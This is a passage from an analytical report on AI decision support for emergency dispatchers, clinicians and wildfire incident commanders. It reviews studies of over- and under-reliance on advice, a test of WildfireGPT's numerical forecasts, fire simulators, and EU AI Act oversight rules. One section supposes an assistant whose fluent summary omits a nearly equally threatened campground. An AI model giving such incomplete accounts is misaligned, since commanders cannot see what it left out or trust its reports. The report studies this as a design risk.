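Overrides usually made decisions worse by this measure. Dispatchers rejected 19 percent of the recommendations they saw, and following all of them would have raised the share of correct decisions by about 4 percentage points, so the program's choice must have been correct about 20 points more often than theirs in the cases they overrode. The measure somewhat favors the program, though, because the researchers weighted its predictions to behave like the early warning score. That score also leaves out some good reasons for sending an ambulance, such as severe pain.

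Dispatchers hardly used the color coding. They followed the program's advice in 81.7 percent of the red cases and 80.3 percent of the orange ones, although it was right in 78.5 percent of the red cases and 67.4 percent of the orange ones. If they had followed every red recommendation and made their own choice in the orange cases, 71.8 percent of decisions would have been correct, almost as many as with full compliance. An agency could leave about half of these decisions to its dispatchers while losing very little accuracy.

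The advice also seems to have saved time. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with advice and 202 seconds without it, although the researchers had not planned to compare these times. Some dispatchers apparently wanted the advice enough to try again when the program hid it. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons that dispatchers had repeated or changed before sending an ambulance, and 200 of these had started in the group without advice.

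Several differences could explain why the Swedish advice had more influence than the Danish alerts. The Swedish dispatchers asked for help when they had a choice to make, and the program's answer was usually right. The Danish alerts interrupted conversations and were usually wrong. Neither trial tested whether the advice saved lives.

### Dispatchers' upgrades in London

Clawson, Olola and colleagues (2007), in *Accuracy of emergency medical dispatchers' subjective ability*, examined a year of calls to the London Ambulance Service. Dispatchers there asked scripted questions from the Medical Priority Dispatch System. The system used the answers to recommend a level of response, which dispatchers could raise. If dispatchers had sensed dangers that the script missed, the patients they upgraded should have been in cardiac arrest more often, or paramedics should have driven more of them to hospital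 with lights and sirens.

The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the protocol was more accurate and consistent than dispatchers' judgment. But the data were too sparse for such a firm conclusion. Patients upgraded to the second-highest level had an estimated 0.89 times the odds of a trip with lights and sirens compared with patients who were not upgraded, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.34 to 2.33. Upgraded patients could therefore have had more than twice the odds. For cardiac arrest, the interval ran from 0 to 41, so wide that it is almost uninformative.

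Clawson also worked for the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, which maintains the protocol, and so had a stake in the result. The Swedish trial is better evidence that overrides can be less accurate than the advice, because it compared the dispatcher's choice with the program's for the same patients.

### False alerts at the Welsh critical care hub

The Emergency Medical Retrieval and Transfer Service (EMRTS) sends specialist teams to critically ill people across Wales. Its staff have an even harder search than the dispatchers in Copenhagen. According to *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026), two people on 12-hour shifts monitor a list of nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and send a team to about 15. They first decide which records to read closely, then whether to listen to a call or phone the scene, and finally whether to send a team.

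EMRTS's *Algorithmic Assist* reports that earlier attempts to flag suitable calls automatically failed, often because they produced too many false alerts. If a program wrongly flagged only 5 percent of unsuitable calls, staff would still get about 99 false flags a day. But if staff use a flag only to decide which record to read, a false one does less damage here than in Copenhagen, because it wastes a little reading time rather than tying up an ambulance.

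A researcher watched the hub's staff for more than 50 hours, then worked with them to test prototypes on simulated call lists. The Health Research Authority's *EMD* summarizes one of these experiments, which examined how a tool's accuracy affects its influence. Earlier work at the hub had found that an accurate tool helped, but related research suggested that an inaccurate one could do harm. EMRTS says the tools could support staff if the advice were well timed, well presented and trustworthy in the staff's eyes. It gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

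### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Automation bias leads to over-reliance. It can cause errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine gave no warning.

The Copenhagen trial included only calls that triggered an alert, so it could not detect errors of omission. The software missed 15 percent of cardiac arrests, and a dispatcher who had learned to wait for alerts might have recognized those arrests later than before.

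Compliance alone doesn't reveal either kind of reliance. Suppose three commanders each get 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| Commander | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Overall agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots every error | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 100 |
| Accepts advice at random | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 68 |
| Accepts all the wrong advice | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 60 |

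All three commanders comply 80 percent of the time, but one makes no mistakes and another makes 40. An agency that tried to raise compliance to 90 percent would worsen the decisions of the commander who makes no mistakes.

Commanders can also make better decisions overall while over-relying on advice. If a commander is right 60 percent of the time alone, the system is right 80 percent of the time, and the commander can't tell which recommendations are wrong, following all of them produces 80 correct decisions out of 100. The commander accepts all 20 wrong recommendations, but rejecting advice at random would reduce the number of correct decisions.

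Even separate figures for right and wrong advice can mislead, because a person may agree with the machine without having relied on it. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) therefore also uses a stricter measure, which counts only cases where the answer a person gave before seeing the advice differs from the advice. It tracks how often people switch to the advice when it is right and how often they keep their own correct answer when it is wrong.

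### Recommendations that arrive after the decision

Emergency software can summarize the facts or recommend what to do. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches in an experiment with 35 clinicians from six US health systems. The clinicians listened to 12 simulated cases of injured children, adapted from real cases, and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each report lasted about 90 seconds, after which the clinicians had 30 seconds to finish answering.

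In some cases the clinicians had no help. In others, a screen collected the findings as they came in and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the rest, the same screen also showed a recommendation on each treatment once the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its accuracy, and they made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

| Comparison | Odds of a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
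|---|---|---|
| Summary against no help | 1.26 times | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Summary and recommendation against no help | 1.80 times | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Summary and recommendation against summary alone | 1.44 times | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the full display was clearly better than no help. The experiment did not establish that the full display was better than the summary alone, so the results don't show which kind of tool to build. Neither display slowed the clinicians down.

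Many clinicians had decided before the recommendation appeared. In a third of the decisions where a recommendation was due, the clinician had already answered and moved on to the next case. In about half of all decisions, clinicians chose their first answer after hearing the ambulance crew's report and the vital signs, but before hearing the examination findings. This resembles the quick recognition that Klein and colleagues found among fire officers.

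The clinicians who did see the recommendations were reluctant to change their minds. They switched in 15 of 66 cases when a correct recommendation contradicted an answer they had already chosen, and in 2 of 31 when a wrong recommendation contradicted a correct answer. Under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance, although one surgical trainee worried about being "more afraid to go against what the AI says" with a real patient. Others feared legal trouble if they overrode the system and the patient did badly.

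The recommendations may not explain the whole improvement. When clinicians settled on an answer while the report was still playing, before any recommendation had appeared, they were correct 64 percent of the time in cases with the full display and about 55 percent of the time in the others. Clinicians who expected a recommendation may have listened more carefully, or saved the harder decisions until it arrived.

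Mastrianni and colleagues point out that early recommendations are more likely to change a decision but rest on less information. They cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the advice before forming their own view. But the participants were not experts, and other studies suggest that people in a hurry find it harder to abandon a wrong answer they saw at the start.

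### How much weight pathologists give to advice

Many recommendations are numbers, such as the chance that a fire will reach a road, and people can move part of the way toward them. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a person first estimates 20 percent, the machine says 40 percent and the person settles on 30 percent, the weight is 0.5.

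In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. The average weight they gave the AI's estimate, calculated with a version of the formula that always gives a result between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 with one (p = 0.017).

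This version of the formula can wrongly give a positive weight when someone moves away from the advice. If the person in the example had moved to 10 percent, the weight would still have been 0.25. The researchers also fitted a regression that does not have this problem, and the weight rose by a similar amount under time pressure, from 0.41 to 0.48. Time pressure therefore probably made the pathologists rely on the advice slightly more. Earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure increases or reduces reliance on automation.

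A weight of 0.54 is not too high in itself, because the best way to combine two independent, equally accurate estimates is to average them, giving each a weight of 0.5. The advice reduced the pathologists' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

The AI's advice improved the estimates on average but led to slightly more wrong decisions about genetic tests. Some of these tests need a sample with at least 25 percent tumor cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of that line. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7 percent, a pathologist who had been right at first followed the AI to the wrong side. Correct advice fixed a mistake in only 29.

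Pathologists dropped a correct estimate after wrong AI advice at the same 7 percent rate with and without the time limit. These mistakes were larger under time pressure, with an average error of 27.8 points instead of 19.4, but there were only 19 in each condition, too few to rule out chance. The rate understates the risk because it is a share of all 560 estimates, and this mistake is possible only when the pathologist starts out right and the AI is wrong. On the other hand, some pathologists would have changed their answers after two weeks even without advice, and the study had no second round without AI to show how many.

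### When more is at stake

Johnson tested whether people check advice more carefully when mistakes have worse consequences. In the study, 52 people recruited online diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 pictures alone and then again with advice from an AI that was wrong about 12 of them. One group could earn a bonus of £1.50 and read that the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50, had to be more accurate to keep it, and read that the disease was life-threatening.

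The high-stakes group took longer to decide with AI than the low-stakes group but was no more accurate, and it followed wrong advice more often (a small to medium effect, r = 0.27). When participants had initially been right and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the correct answer 33 percent of the time in the high-stakes group and 42 percent in the low-stakes group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

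In the low-stakes group, thinking for one standard deviation longer roughly tripled the odds of keeping a correct answer when the advice was wrong. In the high-stakes group, it made almost no difference. Johnson concludes that people under higher stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought, but these estimates suggest only that extra thought no longer helped, without clear evidence that it did harm.

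The experiment had no deadline, so it can't show how stakes and time pressure act together. The two groups also rated the task equally important, which suggests that the larger bonus and frightening description did not make the task feel very different.

### A commander with two AI advisers

In most of these experiments, people made separate decisions, whereas a commander's decisions build on each other and their results may come hours later. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 video-game players each play six games commanding a naval force with five aircraft. In each game, once a minute for up to seven minutes, players had 30 seconds to divide their aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI advised them on defense and another on attack.

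Players scored higher when they sent out defenders late and gradually, but the defense adviser tended to recommend sending them immediately and in groups. The timing of the attack mattered less, so a player who kept losing should have reconsidered the defense first.

After a bad game, players who kept the same defensive strategy often delayed their attack in the next game, but they did this much less often after a good game (p = 0.002 for the difference in pattern). After heavy losses, players shifted toward more cautious strategies overall (r = 0.30, p = 0.043), although becoming more cautious was often the wrong correction.

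Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser. But they inferred the blame from what players changed, and a player might hold back aircraft after a defeat because it feels safer. The sample was also small, and the result for heavy losses depends on where the researchers drew the line between heavy and mild losses.

The problem is realistic. A commander might use one tool to predict where a fire will spread and another to assign crews. If the fire crosses a control line, the prediction may have been wrong, the assignment may have been poor, or both may have been sensible and the wind was bad luck. A commander who knows only the outcome could easily stop using the better tool.

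### Whether these people can stand in for incident commanders

None of these studies tested incident commanders, and each group of participants resembles them in different ways.

| Participants | Similar to incident command | Different from incident command |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers | Real emergencies, with little time | Short decisions about single calls or a few patients |
| Trauma clinicians | Trained to make life-or-death decisions with incomplete information | Recorded cases, with no team and no real patient |
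| Pathologists | Long professional experience | Still images that do not change while they decide |
| People recruited online | Something to lose from a mistake | A fictional task they had just learned |
| Video-game players | Scarce resources, several advisers and delayed results | No command experience, and games that last a few minutes |

Experience is probably the most important difference. The pathologists relied less on the AI with each step up in experience, and those with more than 15 years gave its advice an estimated weight about 0.18 lower than those with under five. The trauma clinicians, who also had relevant training, rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. Experienced commanders on a familiar kind of fire may behave similarly, so anyone designing for them should worry at least as much about under-reliance as about automation bias.

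The rates at which people accepted wrong advice in these experiments should not be applied to emergency commanders, because they depend on how often the machine is wrong and how easily people can check it. A commander can't check tomorrow's wind the way a pathologist can look at an image again. People may also be more willing to reject advice in an experiment than at a real emergency, where an investigator might later ask why they had overridden it.

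Commanders could also resemble the novices in some situations. The small-town officers at the oil pumping station fire, for example, would have had little basis for judging a recommendation. Commanders most need advice in unfamiliar incidents, when they are also least able to tell whether it is wrong. To study this, researchers could give commanders both familiar and unfamiliar simulated incidents, record each commander's plan before showing any advice, and make some of the advice wrong.

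## AI assistants and fire simulators for incident commanders

Fire agencies now use AI every day, but mostly for work that comes before a commander's decision. Jason Fallon, who heads wildland fire intelligence at the U.S. Wildland Fire Service, said in an interview for *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026) that AI was already part of detecting and monitoring fires and sharing information about them nationally. Tools that come closer to choosing an action are mostly still in trials or research.

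| Role | Example | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting fires | Software that scans camera images for smoke | Routine in California |
| Filtering reports | Software that separates real fires from false signals in satellite data | Routine in federal agencies |
| Forecasting spread | Automatic forecasts for newly detected fires | Routine in California |
| Testing "what if" actions | Orange County's fire simulator | Trial due to start this winter |
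| Recommending action | Assigning crews to several fires at once | Mostly research |

Not all of these tools use AI. *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (Hossain, 2026) reports that many spread forecasts rely on established formulas for how fire moves through vegetation, and that researchers are still testing AI forecasts of fire and smoke. The Los Angeles County model for placing engines is an exception in the last row because the department has used it for real decisions. Fallon said research on assigning crews could help officials, but added, "I don't think we know yet to what degree."

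### Detecting fires and forecasting their spread

CAL FIRE, California's state firefighting agency, has more than 1,200 cameras that each produce a panoramic image every two minutes, and AI software scans the images for signs of fire. In 2024 the software detected 22 percent of the fires on land the state protects before anyone called 911, according to Firehouse's *FireFusion 2025* (2025), a report of a talk by CAL FIRE's Phillip SeLegue. The figure doesn't show how many minutes the software gained, how many false alarms it raised or whether the fires stayed smaller. But a false alarm does little harm because staff can check the picture, whereas the dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial could not see the patient.

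The agency also uses FireGuard, a program that tracks fires with Defense Department data. It updates as often as every 10 minutes, with a resolution of about 400 meters, or squares of about 40 acres. Since 95 percent of CAL FIRE's wildfires never exceed 10 acres, most would fit inside one square, so FireGuard is more useful for following the few that grow. Each new detection automatically starts a spread forecast, which feeds into the dispatch system.

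Fire agencies used spread forecasts well before the current interest in AI. Orange County Fire Authority (2020) describes a program that combined a plane carrying sensors with forecasts from a supercomputer. Daily Dispatch reports that the program supported the response to more than 45 fires over 150 days. During one of them, the Tick Fire, Los Angeles County officials determined which evacuations were needed within 15 minutes of receiving the fire's perimeter and forecast. The program chose this case to illustrate its successes, so it does not show how the forecasts performed on the other fires.

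A fire officer writing for FireRescue1 describes getting such a forecast by phone. It maps the fire's spread in 30-minute steps and counts the people and properties in its path. But forecasts like this often assume that nobody fights the fire. ABC7's *How cutting-edge technology at a SoCal emergency operations center helps firefighters* describes a Los Angeles system that predicts where a fire will go if left to burn. That helps an official decide whom to evacuate, but a commander choosing where to build a fire line needs to know how that line would change the fire's spread.

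### The Orange County test

In October 2026 the Orange County Fire Authority agreed to test software that simulates the effects of firefighting. Turner (2026) reports in *OCFA to test Paladin Industries software in Orange County* that the test will begin this winter. A commander will be able to replay a past fire, add a containment line or fire retardant, and see how the fire's path changes. Division chief Mike Sheehan said this could be particularly useful in places that burn repeatedly, such as the area along Laguna Canyon Road. The authority also hopes to use the simulations to write fire plans and to show homeowners how fire-resistant plants could affect a fire.

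Firefighters can already practice on other simulators. Mustang News describes one at Cal Poly, a California university, where users can simulate tanker drops, hose lines and bulldozers. A plausible fire is enough for a training exercise, but the simulator has to get the effect of each action right if commanders are to learn what would have happened at a real fire.

Matching past fires is not enough to show that. Suppose a fire burned 800 acres after crews built a line along a road, and the developers have two versions of their simulator.

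| Version | Simulated area without the line | Simulated area with the line | Acres the line appears to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast fire, effective line | 1,500 | 800 | 700 |
| Slow fire, weak line | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

Both versions reproduce the real fire exactly, but a commander deciding whether the line is worth the danger to a crew would get very different answers from them.

To find out which version is right, testers need to check the spread and the firefighting separately. They could compare the simulated spread with what happened before the first crews arrived, when nobody was slowing the fire. They could also enter the lines crews built on other fires and see how often the simulator correctly predicts which held. These should be fires the developers did not use to tune the software, since an analyst can adjust the inputs until almost any past fire matches.

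The simulator can still help commanders compare tactics when its acreage predictions are off. If it predicts 600 acres burned with a line on one ridge and 900 with a line on another, and both figures are 30 percent too high, the first ridge is still the better choice. An error that favors one tactic is more serious. If the simulator overrates retardant in strong wind, for example, commanders could learn from it to rely on retardant when it is least effective.

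Even an accurate simulator might not improve commanders' decisions. As with the Risk Management Assistance dashboard, a randomized trial could show whether it does. The authority would train half its commanders with the simulator and give the rest an equal amount of ordinary training, then compare their plans for the same unfamiliar fires. The test would be a success if the simulator group made clearly better plans. If commanders only enjoyed the simulator, or used it to illustrate plans they had already made, that would be little evidence of its effect on decisions.

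Paladin could also let outside researchers run its software on the same fires as other simulators. UL's Fire Safety Research Institute recently tested a variety of wildfire risk models together, according to *Roadmap for Wildfire Risk Modeling Released by UL FSRI* (Nicol, 2026).

Paladin's founder, Jackson Yip, told reporters that the company avoids AI "because then we can dig into the reasons why decisions were made." This helps in training, where a commander may want to know why a fire crossed a line. But a model that is easy to inspect can still be wrong. Reviewers could trace the strange results of the 2004 Fire Program Analysis model to its assumptions, but the results were still unusable.

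### WildfireGPT's numerical forecasts

WildfireGPT is a chatbot for people who manage wildfire risk. It looks up fire records, climate projections and research papers before answering a question. *Assessing WildfireGPT* (Ramesh, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the chatbot could also make numerical forecasts. Its developers had not designed it for this, but the researchers worried that people would use it that way because it was convenient.

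The researchers compared how well the chatbot WildfireGPT and TabNet, a machine-learning model for tables of data, predicted fire radiative power. This is the rate at which a fire radiates energy, and it indicates the fire's intensity. The researchers trained TabNet on NASA fire data and weather records from 2020 and tested it on data from July 2021. For WildfireGPT, they turned each table row into a long sentence listing the weather, soil and vegetation, and asked it for one exact number.

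TabNet's average error was 3 percent of the true value, compared with 172 percent for WildfireGPT. TabNet explained about 40 percent of the variation in fire intensity, while WildfireGPT explained none. The chatbot's answers to the three sample prompts the researchers published were far too high.

| Sample | WildfireGPT's prediction | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Shrubland | 325 | 6.1 |
| Mixed forest | 750 | 37.2 |
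| Grassland | 650 | 6.8 |

The size of TabNet's advantage is unclear because the published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports an average absolute error of 14.8 and an average squared error of 3.4 for WildfireGPT. This is impossible if both use the same scale, because the average squared error can't be smaller than the square of the average absolute error, which is about 220. TabNet's average error also falls from 10.6 in a preliminary test to 0.055 in the final one, perhaps because the researchers rescaled the data.

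The comparison also put WildfireGPT at a disadvantage. TabNet had learned from a large set of measured fires, while the sample prompts included no past measurements of fire intensity. The prompts also contained an obvious mistake, a relative humidity of about 298, which looks like a temperature in kelvins. A human analyst would probably have asked about it before giving a number. WildfireGPT answered in watts per square meter, whereas the NASA data give a fire's power in megawatts, so it may have been estimating a different quantity.

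WildfireGPT runs on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Current models are far more capable, so we can't tell from the study how well they would do on this task. The results are still a good reason for an agency to test an assistant on a specific kind of forecast before relying on it. Ramesh and colleagues suggest combining a language model with a specialized forecasting model. The assistant could then run the forecasting model and explain the results instead of producing its own number.

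### How fluent text can hide uncertainty

An assistant's summary can leave out important risks even when the forecast behind it is good. In the earlier example of ten simulated fires, the ranch had a 50 percent chance of burning, the campground 40 percent and the town 20 percent. An assistant might write, "The fire will most likely move east toward the ranch. Consider evacuating it this afternoon." This is clear and agrees with the simulations, but it omits the campground, which is almost as likely to burn and has five times as many buildings.

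A burn-probability map with 20-point bands would show the campground in the same color as the ranch. The software has to calculate a value for every cell on the map, so a commander who wonders about the campground can check the map. If a written summary doesn't mention a place, the commander can't tell whether the assistant judged it safe, left it out to save space or never checked it.

Words such as "likely" can mean different probabilities to different readers, as can "probable worst case" in Victoria. A language model can also describe a guess as smoothly as a well-tested forecast, so readers can't tell from the style which one they are reading.

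Maps have weaknesses too. In experiments, fire managers responded only weakly to probability contours, and a map can be based on old vegetation data without showing it. Text is better for stating assumptions, such as that nobody is fighting the fire. A good assistant could therefore show the map beside its summary, list the probability for every place it checked, and state how old the data are. Ramesh and colleagues measured how accurate the forecasts were but not how people read them, so their study can't show whether commanders would notice a missing warning.

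### What volunteer fire brigades needed in a flood

Commanders may need basic information before they need an AI assistant. In *FireOPS*, Wallner, Riegler and colleagues (2026) describe a platform they built for volunteer fire brigades in Upper Austria, where they also volunteer. In September 2024, when the platform was still a pilot, a flood hit the district of Perg, and brigades there handled 233 incidents in four days, 91 of them on the first day.

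The developers observed that the most useful feature was a single map at the command center. It showed every active incident, every unit sent out and how busy each municipality was. They also found several gaps:

- Commanders had to phone station chiefs or wait for radio calls to learn how many volunteers were coming.
- Alarms reached the platform through one server, which users said slowed down when the region was busy.
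- Brigades arriving from outside the pilot could not see the map.
- Crews looked up questions about pumps, water rescue and hazardous materials in paper manuals or asked over the radio.

The developers have since added "coming" and "not coming" buttons, a second alarm feed by radio and a public app. They have also built an AI assistant that searches about 27,000 fire-service documents. As of May 2026, the assistant was not yet in regular use, and the developers had not measured how often it gave wrong answers.

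Users seem to have cared more about the other improvements. Of the 204 comments they made in the app, 79 were about the map and live vehicle status and 45 about who was coming. Only 11 were about the manuals and similar reference features, including requests for an assistant. But the comments came from 29 people, who were probably more interested in technology than most volunteers. The developers also had no independent evaluation, and the 27 brigades in the pilot had chosen to join early.

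By May 2026, 132 brigades had installed the platform, about 15 percent of those in Upper Austria. Wallner and colleagues do not claim that it made responses faster. Their flood records suggest that an optimizer would have had trouble assigning the nearest free vehicle, because the data often did not show whether a vehicle was still at its station, on the road or at work. For 30 percent of vehicle dispatches, nobody recorded when the vehicle arrived, and the recorded departure time was almost always a copy of the dispatch time.

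### Dispatch under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists such systems, including those intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, to prioritize their dispatch, or to triage emergency patients.

These rules would probably cover the cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen, the program that ranked waiting patients in Sweden, and software that decides which fire gets the next crew. They probably would not cover a map of likely fire spread, or the FireOPS assistant as long as it only answers questions from manuals. Software that moves idle ambulances before anyone calls, as in Flevoland, is harder to classify. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so some older optimization tools may be exempt from requirements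 that apply to a newer tool doing the same job.

Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, notice when something is wrong, ignore or reverse its recommendations, and stop it. The Act specifically mentions that these people should remain aware of automation bias. A service that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

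These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments that took effect in July moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendments kept the Act's overall structure and risk-based approach (Cooley, *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). The original Act also gave existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. Many emergency services are public authorities, so some dispatch systems may not have to comply for years.

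Letting dispatchers override recommendations does not guarantee good oversight. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers' overrides usually made decisions worse by the researchers' measure. A service could meet the formal requirement by training its dispatchers and giving them an override button, yet never learn whether their overrides help patients. It could check by comparing the logs that high-risk systems must keep with patient outcomes.

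### Who answers for a bad outcome

The AI Act regulates how organizations build and use these systems, but it does not cover who must compensate people harmed by them. The EU revised its product liability rules in 2024 to cover software, so someone injured by a defective tool may be able to claim compensation from its developer. Under the US wildfire rules, the incident commander remains responsible for the safety of everyone on the fire, whatever software the commander uses. Fallon likewise told Axios that fire officials stay "in control of directing the strategy and action".

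Commanders should be blamed for following bad advice only if they could have recognized it as bad. Fallon gave the example of a model that doesn't account for people at the end of a road who have no vehicles. A commander who knows about them but follows an evacuation plan that assumes everyone can drive should be held responsible for the result. If the agency had the information but never entered it, the agency is more at fault. If the software contains an error that no user could have seen, most of the responsibility belongs to its developer and the officials who approved it.

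Commanders can also be blamed for rejecting the software's advice, and investigators can find an override more easily than a decision to follow the advice. Suppose a commander disagrees with the software in 100 cases and is right in 70 of them. Always overriding it would lead to 30 wrong decisions, while always following it would lead to 70. If investigators blame commanders only for overrides that go wrong, a commander who wants to avoid blame will always follow the software and make 40 more wrong decisions than by overriding it.

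The opposite policy also has a drawback, because commanders who can never defend a decision by citing the software's advice have less reason to accept that advice when it is better than their own judgment.

Investigators can avoid both problems by judging how good the decision was, whether or not the commander followed the advice. They need the forecast that was on the screen at the time, because a forecast updated an hour later may differ. They should also examine what the agency did before the emergency. If it required commanders to use a tool it had never tested, the officials who imposed that requirement bear more responsibility than a commander who had 30 seconds to decide and followed the tool's advice.
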